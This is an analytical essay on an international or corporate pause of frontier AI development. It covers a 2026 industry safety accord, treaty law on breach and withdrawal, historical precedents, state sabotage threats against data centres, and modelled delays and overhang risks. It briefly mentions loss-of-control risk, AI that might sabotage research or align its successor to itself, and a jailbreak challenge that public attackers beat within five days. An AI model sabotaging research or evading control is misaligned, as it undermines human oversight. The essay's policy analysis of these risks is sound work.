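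The Trump administration's main answer to the summer's incidents was a voluntary agreement with companies. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

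- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

None of these layers requires a company to stop training. A board committee could order a stop to fix a problem, but that would still be the company's own decision, as it is under its policies.

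Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which leaves room for a tougher regime. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". The bills in Congress that would let officials block a dangerous model would go much further.

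China's own documents are more supportive of international rules, though they do not propose a pause. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to stay under human control. It also says every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes exclusive groups and the disruption of AI supply chains, a clear reference to American chip controls. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which added preventing loss of control to its principles.

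Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) reports that Xi raised both themes in Washington, where he wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control and to use each other's strengths "rather than guard against each other".

Xi's language is compatible with a triggered pause, since a system that humans cannot control would violate China's stated principle. China would be harder to persuade to accept a halt that froze both countries where they stand, because it would preserve an American lead while the chip controls continued. Chinese negotiators would probably ask in return for relief from the controls, which the American government regards as part of its defence. That bargain would require the United States to ease the controls before it could be sure that China would keep to the pause.

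Trump's public statements fit the version of the race without catastrophic risk better than the version with it, although his interest in minimum guardrails suggests his view could change. Xi's statements suggest more concern about the technology itself. But speeches commit a government to little, and China has not offered to stop any particular training run.

### The rest of the world

Other governments were more willing to talk about limits at the United Nations in September. The Future of Life Institute's president, a campaigner, describes the session in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). On Monday 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address, but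 Trump opposed any international scheme for governing AI. On Wednesday, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman briefed the Security Council and asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

Finland and Norway would lose little in a pause, because they have no frontier company to stop. Their support is still useful, since a treaty needs many countries to deny chips to those that stay out. But their signatures cannot replace those of the United States and China. Each of these two can veto a binding Security Council resolution, so the Council could not impose a pause on either.

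Aguirre welcomed calls for pacing but wanted every country to act at once, with licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement. Countries could also close their markets to companies that fail to meet basic safety requirements. That may be the strongest measure available to governments without frontier companies of their own, especially if the European Union adopts it. It would not stop a company from using a model internally, however.

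### What treaty law allows

An American president would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to join a binding treaty. In 1999, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, and that treaty has never entered into force. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but a successor can drop it more easily.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for leaving or suspending a treaty. Negotiators can replace most of these rules with their own. China joined the convention in 1997. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as binding custom.

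The most important rule for a pause lets parties suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A late report on chip numbers would hardly qualify, but a secret training run far above the limit would. If a treaty has only two parties, the injured one can suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do so by unanimous agreement, and a state that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

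Any other party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a pause on frontier AI would probably qualify too.

The right to suspend the treaty after a breach makes joining less risky. In the race without catastrophic risk, a government that pauses while its rival races gets a payoff of 0. If it can discover the breach and start again, its payoff is closer to 4, minus what it loses from the lead its rival has gained. Suspension can't restore the lost months, so the protection depends on how well inspections detect breaches. A serious breach by one major party could also free all the others at once, so a French or Indian company might resume training because of a breach in Nevada.

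The default procedure is also slow. A state must give written notice and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. AI models can improve a great deal in that time, so a pause treaty would need its own faster procedure, with a deadline for the accused state to open the suspected site.

The rule on changed circumstances gives governments a much weaker excuse for leaving a treaty. A state can invoke it only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use the rule to leave a treaty on building dams on the Danube. Among other changes, Hungary cited advances in environmental knowledge, but the Court held that these advances were not completely unforeseen.

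A government that wanted to resume AI development because of better algorithms or new safety research would have the same problem, because the drafters of any pause expect algorithms to improve and most hope that safety research will too. If the parties want the limits to change in response to new science, the treaty has to provide for that.

Withdrawal is easier where a treaty allows it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state can leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The state must also give at least twelve months' notice.

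In February 2019, the United States accused Russia of building a missile forbidden by the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. It suspended its own obligations under the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, then left in August. Russia denied the violation, and no court ruled on the dispute.

Under MIRI's draft, a state must wait a year and give up its large chip clusters before it can leave. A government that had decided to race would probably keep the chips and break the treaty. The clause would still be useful, because the other parties would see from the refusal to hand over the chips that the state planned to race.

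### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported one expert's view that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. The closest nuclear precedent for a quick pause was informal.

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most nuclear tests. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American testing for a year once talks on a ban began, and Britain did the same. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November, after the talks had opened, and then stopped as well. The start of negotiations therefore triggered the pause, and the three governments were bound only by their own announcements.

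The pause lasted nearly three years. New data from American underground tests suggested that the network would miss more explosions than the experts had thought, and the negotiators argued about how many inspections to allow. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

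At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists had been getting ready while the talks continued. The United States needed two weeks to carry out a small underground test and until the following April to resume testing in the atmosphere. President Kennedy said the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

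A government could prepare for the end of an AI pause in the same way, by collecting data, improving algorithms and building permitted data centres. It would then be months ahead when it left. American scientists also continued some work during the nuclear test moratorium, including a few dozen tiny experiments with almost no nuclear yield, because they judged that these did not count as tests.

The pause did some good by keeping the issue under discussion. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to verify. An AI treaty might similarly cover large training runs and leave out small-scale research on algorithms.

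But nuclear tests are easier to detect than training runs because they shake the ground and release radioactive material that spreads across borders. The moratorium also didn't restrict existing arsenals, and by 1958 few people thought that one more test might destroy the country that carried it out. The governments were in a race much like the one without catastrophic risk, so it is a little surprising that they refrained from testing for so long.

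### Whaling and the right to object

In 1982, after whalers had depleted one species after another for decades, three-quarters of the International Whaling Commission's members voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Scientists still disagreed about how many whales remained, and supporters of the ban argued that hunting should stop until someone knew.

Catches fell sharply, and several species have recovered well. But the whaling convention lets a member escape a new limit by objecting within a set period. Norway objected and still hunts whales commercially. Japan also objected, but withdrew after the United States threatened its access to American fishing waters. It then continued whaling under an exception for scientific research, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan started a new programme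 and left the commission in 2019.

Under a pause treaty, companies could describe capability work as safety research, just as Japan described commercial whaling as science. A right to object would make it easier for governments to join, but those with the most advanced AI would be the most likely to use it.

The commission had planned to review the ban by 1990. Setting new commercial limits requires a three-quarters majority, as adopting the ban did, and the commission has never reached one, even after its scientists developed a cautious method for calculating the limits. The ban is therefore still in force some four decades after it began.

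Whaling was also a small and declining industry when the ban began. No country expected it to bring global dominance, so Norway's refusal to accept the ban did not force others to follow. If a major country refused an AI pause, the others would face far more pressure to refuse too.

### Montreal and limits that change with the science

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, is a better model for keeping limits up to date. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier. The link between the hole and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols, was not yet firmly established, but governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

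The treaty requires regular scientific assessments and lets the parties adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if they can't, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limits bind all parties, including those who voted against them, without further ratification. In 1990, the parties replaced the planned 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later, they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996.

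A compute limit needs this kind of rule even more, because it would have to fall by about two-thirds a year to keep up with the threefold improvement in algorithms that MIRI cites. If every change needed the Senate's approval, the limit would soon be useless. But China and the United States would have to accept that other countries could outvote them, which would be hard for both. MIRI's draft avoids this by giving them control of the Executive Council, but this also lets either one block a change.

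The protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and a fund helps developing countries pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Cutting off chips from countries outside a pause would put similar pressure on them to join, though not much on a country that can make its own.

Compliance with the ban on CFCs has not been perfect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery, so monitoring worked, but it took about six years to reveal the increase. A secret AI project could finish in far less time, and it would not release a gas that foreign scientists could measure.

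The largest difference between cutting CFCs and pausing AI is the incentive. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports American government estimates that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The United States preferred restraint whatever the others did, so it was in neither of the races in the tables. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes. An AI company has no obvious substitute for more capable AI, though it might earn something from safer or cheaper versions of its existing models.

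### The pause on gain-of-function research

The American pause on gain-of-function research had the clearest trigger of these cases. In 2014, staff at a government laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, another laboratory accidentally contaminated a harmless flu sample with a deadly strain, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause such experiments voluntarily.

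The pause covered 21 projects at first, according to the director of the National Institutes of Health, and the agency later let ten of them continue. It ended in December 2017, after just over three years, when the government adopted a new procedure for reviewing such research. Nobody had shown by then that the experiments were safe. The temporary pause in the bill from Sanders and Casar would end in a similar way, once a new department had staff and rules.

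This case shows that a government can stop dangerous research quickly after an incident, even without proof that a disaster is likely. The government did not need a treaty because it was paying for the work. It had no comparable control over privately funded experiments or laboratories abroad. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so an American president would need a law or the companies' agreement to stop it in the same way.

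The government also gave up little by stopping. A few foreign laboratories might publish interesting papers first, but nobody thought they would gain a decisive advantage over the United States, which made it easier for the government to act alone and to wait.

### A penalty that nobody can veto

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Its designers expected Russia or China to use a veto to protect Iran if it cheated, so they created a procedure, which diplomats called the snapback, that let a veto restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Any state that had made the deal could report serious non-compliance to the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief, and any one permanent member could veto that vote.

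The deal was a political agreement that never went to the Senate. Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, though inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. From 2019, Iran exceeded those limits step by step. When the United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, most of the Council held that it had lost that right by leaving.

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. The Security Council failed to pass a resolution to continue sanctions relief, so the sanctions returned on 27 September. The legal mechanism worked as designed, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, Iran reduced its cooperation with inspectors, and by 2026 the United States was at war with Iran.

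A pause treaty could use this reversal. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each block a finding that it had cheated. The treaty could instead provide that if either country made a formal accusation with evidence, the other parties' duty to pause would lapse after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep it. Neither country could then use its veto to hold a rival to a pause that it was breaking itself.

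The disadvantage is that either country could end the pause with a false accusation. Requiring an inspection during the 30 days would make such an exit harder to justify, though a government set on leaving could ignore the findings. The Iranian case also involved several powerful states punishing a much weaker one. Sanctions on China would hurt the countries that imposed them, and few governments would dare sanction the United States.

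### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rival states might restrain each other without a treaty. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI will have its project sabotaged by rivals, who fear either that it will succeed or that the developers will lose control.

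A rival would first spy on the project, then covertly damage its training runs with cyberattacks, and then openly attack the data centre's power or cooling. If all this failed, it could bomb the site. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers already face this threat, since a large data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage. To keep the situation stable, they want states to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough to avoid false alarms.

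Sabotage reduces the value of racing alone in the first table. Suppose a successful attack leaves the racing country with 0 instead of 10. If attacks succeed more than 40 percent of the time, racing alone is worth less on average than the 6 each country gets when both pause. Each country then does better by pausing if the other pauses, even if neither government fears a catastrophe. This approach also avoids the slowest parts of diplomacy, because governments don't have to sign an agreement or trust each other.

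The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold replied in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the threat depends on seeing how close a rival is to superintelligence. Counting chips and data centres could mislead if the important advance is a new algorithm. A government might miss the breakthrough, or mistake something else for one and attack.

Arnold's objection is strong, because sabotage requires much the same information as a treaty but gives each side more reason to hide it. A government can open its data centres to show that it is complying with a treaty, but if a rival is threatening sabotage, opening them would help the rival choose what to attack. Governments under that threat would probably spread out their chips, bury their facilities and keep their progress secret.

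A threat of sabotage also works only if a state knows what would trigger an attack and can avoid doing it. In the Cold War, a government knew that it would suffer retaliation only if it launched a nuclear attack. There is no such clear boundary between ordinary AI development and a bid for dominance. Anthropic's models already lead a quarter of its research. Beijing should have attacked by now if it considers that a reason to attack, and if it doesn't, the threat has so far done nothing to slow the company.

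Covert sabotage might delay one project by a few weeks or months, and fear of it might make a government more willing to negotiate. But the attacks most likely to stop a determined superpower also risk war with it. A government would probably order such an attack only if it was convinced that its rival's AI was about to cause a disaster, and a government that frightened would have had good reason to agree to a pause much earlier.

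## How much time a pause buys and how it ends

Covert sabotage might set a rival's AI project back by weeks or months. The AI Futures Project estimates that most of the peaceful measures Amodei proposed or adopted in November 2026 would gain no more time than that. Its estimate comes from a model of how quickly AI improves once it does much of its own research.

### The estimated delays

The estimates mostly refer to two milestones. The first is when AI does AI research as well as the best people, so a company no longer needs human researchers. The second is when AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

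| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks to the first milestone, 4 weeks to the second | The company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | 2 months to the first milestone, 3.5–5 months to the second | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small |
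| 15 percent cap on AI research compute | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" | It starts in January 2027 |

Lifland gives the first three estimates as medians and stresses that the results for the longer waiting period could vary widely. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The figure for the cap is a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean.

Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and measured the delay to superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They point out that a waiting period this short would not give the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped to get from pacing.

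The model's starting point is also uncertain. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI would probably reach the first milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. Until then, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 percent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors but doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

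A variant by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changes how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a research result has real value, which is hard to measure. If this judgement improves at the rate the Project assumes, the variant reaches the second milestone in June 2027. At a sixth of that rate, it does so in February 2029, 20 months later, a longer delay than any measure in the table would achieve. A wrong starting date doesn't necessarily make the estimated delays wrong, but if AI contributes less to research than the Project thinks, keeping new models out of research will also cause less delay.

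*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different method, based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. If compute grows half as fast, task length does too, so a doubling that took six months would take a year. This assumes that AI can't cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone, the outcome the AI Futures Project fears most.

### Why one late training run matters so little

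While Anthropic waits to pretrain its next model, its researchers can still test new algorithms, post-train the models they have and use the best one to help with their research. They lose only the extra help the next model would have given them. If that model would have made research 6 percent faster, going without it for 42 days sets them back about two and a half days.

A training run delayed by six weeks also starts with better methods. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the run will be about 13 percent more efficient than if it had started on time.

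A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. Slower research delays each later model, and these delays add up, so a 60-day wait can postpone a distant milestone by more than 60 days. Lifland and colleagues argue that their much longer wait, perhaps nine months, would also postpone the point at which AI can sabotage research and align the next model to itself.

The compute cap has the largest effect because it reduces the experiments themselves. Larsen and Dean argue that any real slowdown has to cut something research needs, such as computing power or labour, or make companies use it less efficiently.

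Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. That can be true even if Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days is right, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead while the delay barely changes when somebody builds dangerous AI.

### What a company could do with the time

A delay makes AI safer only if people use it to reduce the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much a company could lower the risk by moving computing power into safety research.

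The company initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of losing control of the AI on the way. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project.

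The pace of research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving the research share cuts the pace to 71 percent. With a fixed number of chips, 18 months of research would take about 25. But the company's chips double every six months, so its research capacity doubles every year. After *y* years at full speed, its total research is proportional to 2ʸ − 1, which is 1.83 after a year and a half. To do the same amount of research at 71 percent of the pace, the company needs 2ʸ − 1 to reach 2.59, which takes 22.1 months. Halving capability research therefore gains only 4.1 months.

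Gan's main result involves no delay at all. The company takes compute from its customers, who lose the equivalent of about two months' service, and gives it to safety research:

- If safety research gets about 15 percent of compute throughout, the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent.
- If it gets more than a third at the start and gradually returns to 5 percent, the risk falls to 51 percent.

Early safety research is worth more because its findings reduce all the later danger. Customers also lose less when the research happens early, since the models they give up are weaker. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the second plan lowers it to 14 percent.

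Slowing development becomes more worthwhile when customers can give up more service. If they give up six times as much, the best plans delay capabilities by up to three to five months, and the risk falls to between 15 and 21 percent.

Even with the smaller sacrifice, slowing research frees up compute with less loss than rationing customers does if research already uses more than 64 percent of the total. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those accounts that the company should slow capability research rather than ration its customers further. But the 73 percent includes free users, so research's share might be below 64 percent.

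The model can't show that pausing works, because Gan assumed that it does. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. For the main result, Gan also assumed that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger instead continues, a fixed plan with the same sacrifice leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

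The results are also less reliable if safety research makes AI models more capable as a side effect. Gan models only one company and represents its rivals with a 12-month limit on delays. The model is most useful for showing how someone who accepts these assumptions should divide the compute.

### Conditions for lifting an international limit

In a July paper, Finke asks when the parties to an international limit on training compute should raise or end it. The older treaties Finke reviewed offer little guidance, because they set time limits or rules for leaving but don't define success.

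The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons was to last 15 years, with an optional five-year extension. After a minimum period, any party to the Washington treaty limiting warships could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, as Japan eventually did.

Finke compares possible conditions by four properties, listed here from most to least important:

- **Accuracy:** The condition holds only when the risk is really under control, even if companies try to satisfy the wording and miss the point.
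- **Sovereignty:** Governments keep enough freedom to change their minds that they have less reason to cheat.
- **Verifiability:** Everyone can tell whether the condition holds.
- **Precedent:** Earlier agreements have used something similar successfully.

The grades in the table are Finke's own judgements.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
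| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Parties choose the condition later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress on safety and preparedness is the only highly accurate condition for lifting the limit. The parties could ask a council of experts to compare the chance of human extinction with and without the limit, or give the council a list of research problems to check off. Governments might dislike the first approach because the experts could weigh the dangers differently than the governments do. The obstacle to the second is that nobody has a list of problems whose solutions would make AI safe.

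Finke recommends that the limit last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

Under Finke's proposal, a state could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

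This plan lets governments act before they know what safety will require. But extending the limit also needs agreement, so a government that wants to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties approve the conditions, which would stop one minor country from blocking them, but not the United States or China.

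### How each ending can fail

With a fixed end date, everybody knows when the pause will end, but the danger may be just as great then as when the pause began. Companies that expect to resume can spend the pause preparing, and anyone who opposes renewal knows when to put pressure on governments. The date can also be too late, for example if researchers solve the main problems in the first year of a five-year pause.

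Ending a pause when developers meet a safety standard avoids setting an arbitrary date, but their systems might meet the standard without being safe. In one test Finke describes, people with strong incentives to make an AI system produce harmful output spent about 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Lifting a pause after the first result would have been too early.

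A pause can also fail in the opposite way, if nobody can meet the standard for ending it. A database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. If a pause could end only after a year without incidents, it might never end, and somebody who wanted to prolong it could deliberately cause an incident. A pause that required proof of safety could also last forever if capable models cannot be proven safe.

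When the parties vote on whether to continue a pause, the result depends heavily on what happens if they disagree. Suppose two governments vote every year, each is 90 percent likely to want the pause to continue, and their votes are independent. If both have to approve each renewal, the pause has a 35 percent chance of surviving five votes. If both have to agree to end it, the chance is 95 percent.

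If a pause expires unless every party renews it, a new president or a bad year for the economy could end it. If it continues until every party agrees to end it, one government can block development for reasons unrelated to safety, as either the United States or China could under MIRI's draft. The parties could reduce both problems by setting a review date, keeping the limit in place for a short period if they disagree, and raising it one step at a time. Small steps also make mistakes less harmful, although governments can't undo a step once developers have published a dangerous model's weights.

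### The jump after a pause

Lifland warns of a software overhang, in which ideas pile up during a pause. If chips pile up too, AI could improve even faster once the pause ends.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies this worry to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would pause software progress from about 2030 while companies kept adding chips. The world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The Project estimates that a tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

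Ideas would also accumulate during a pause. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms, and an international body would ban the dangerous ones. A country that broke the agreement could use all the banned methods at once. Each government would also be tempted to break the agreement first, knowing that a rival might get superintelligence within a week.

The figure for 2040 is very uncertain because it applies a rule of thumb across a 10,000-fold increase in chips. But even a short pause could cause a smaller jump in research speed. At Plan A's early rate, compute grows about fivefold in a year, which by the same rule makes research about three times as fast. After a one-year pause, an explosion that would have taken 12 months would take about four. It would end only four months later than without the pause, and people would have a third as much time to respond to the most dangerous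 models.

They would at least have had a year to prepare. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses Gan's model and also assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing during a pause, but it assumes that safety research continues too. Whether a pause is worth the larger stock of chips depends on how much researchers can learn from the weaker models. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pauses don't maximise the time available when capabilities become critical. It recommends limits on research compute that change over time and a tax on deployment that begins at a certain level of capability.

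AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only under two conditions. The limit has to end suddenly or someone has to evade it, and AI has to be able to catch up with where it would have been without the limit. Raising the limit in steps avoids a sudden end if the end is planned, but not if the treaty collapses.

Under Plan A, if either the United States or China cheated, the other could shut down and destroy its data centres. This threat is meant to keep the pause from collapsing. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within American reach. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other.

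Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated and China responded, both would lose their data centres, and the United States might already have copied its best model elsewhere. China might prefer to race. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and much of the automated economy to be effective, so leaders would hesitate, and a delay of a few days could be too long.

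Another answer is to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. That would leave much less unused computing power if the agreement failed. But it might mean relying on smaller models whose reasoning is harder for people to read, and stolen algorithms could help secret projects.

Forethought leans towards limiting chips first because governments could allow more later, whereas few would agree to destroy valuable data centres they had already built. That seems right, though the case is weaker for anyone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain without a slowdown. A faster explosion can't add much to a 99 percent risk, but if the risk is 10 percent, the overhang could easily do more harm than the pause does good. MIRI's draft would restrict research on both algorithms and chips, so fewer unused ideas would build up.

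### When a company decides

When a company pauses voluntarily, its executives usually decide when to resume, as OpenAI's did with Astra and Anthropic's will with its next pretraining run. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay lapses once the company loses its lead, so a rival can also end a pause there by catching up, even if nothing has become safer.

Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but his statement includes no test for reaching that conclusion and no condition for starting again. A treaty with a clause like this would leave each government to decide for itself whether to stop.

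It can be hard to tell whether a company has paused. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the six-week delay wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on post-training anyway. Another expected a whistleblower to come forward if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. The embedded evaluators might be able to use the company's records to check whether it had paused.
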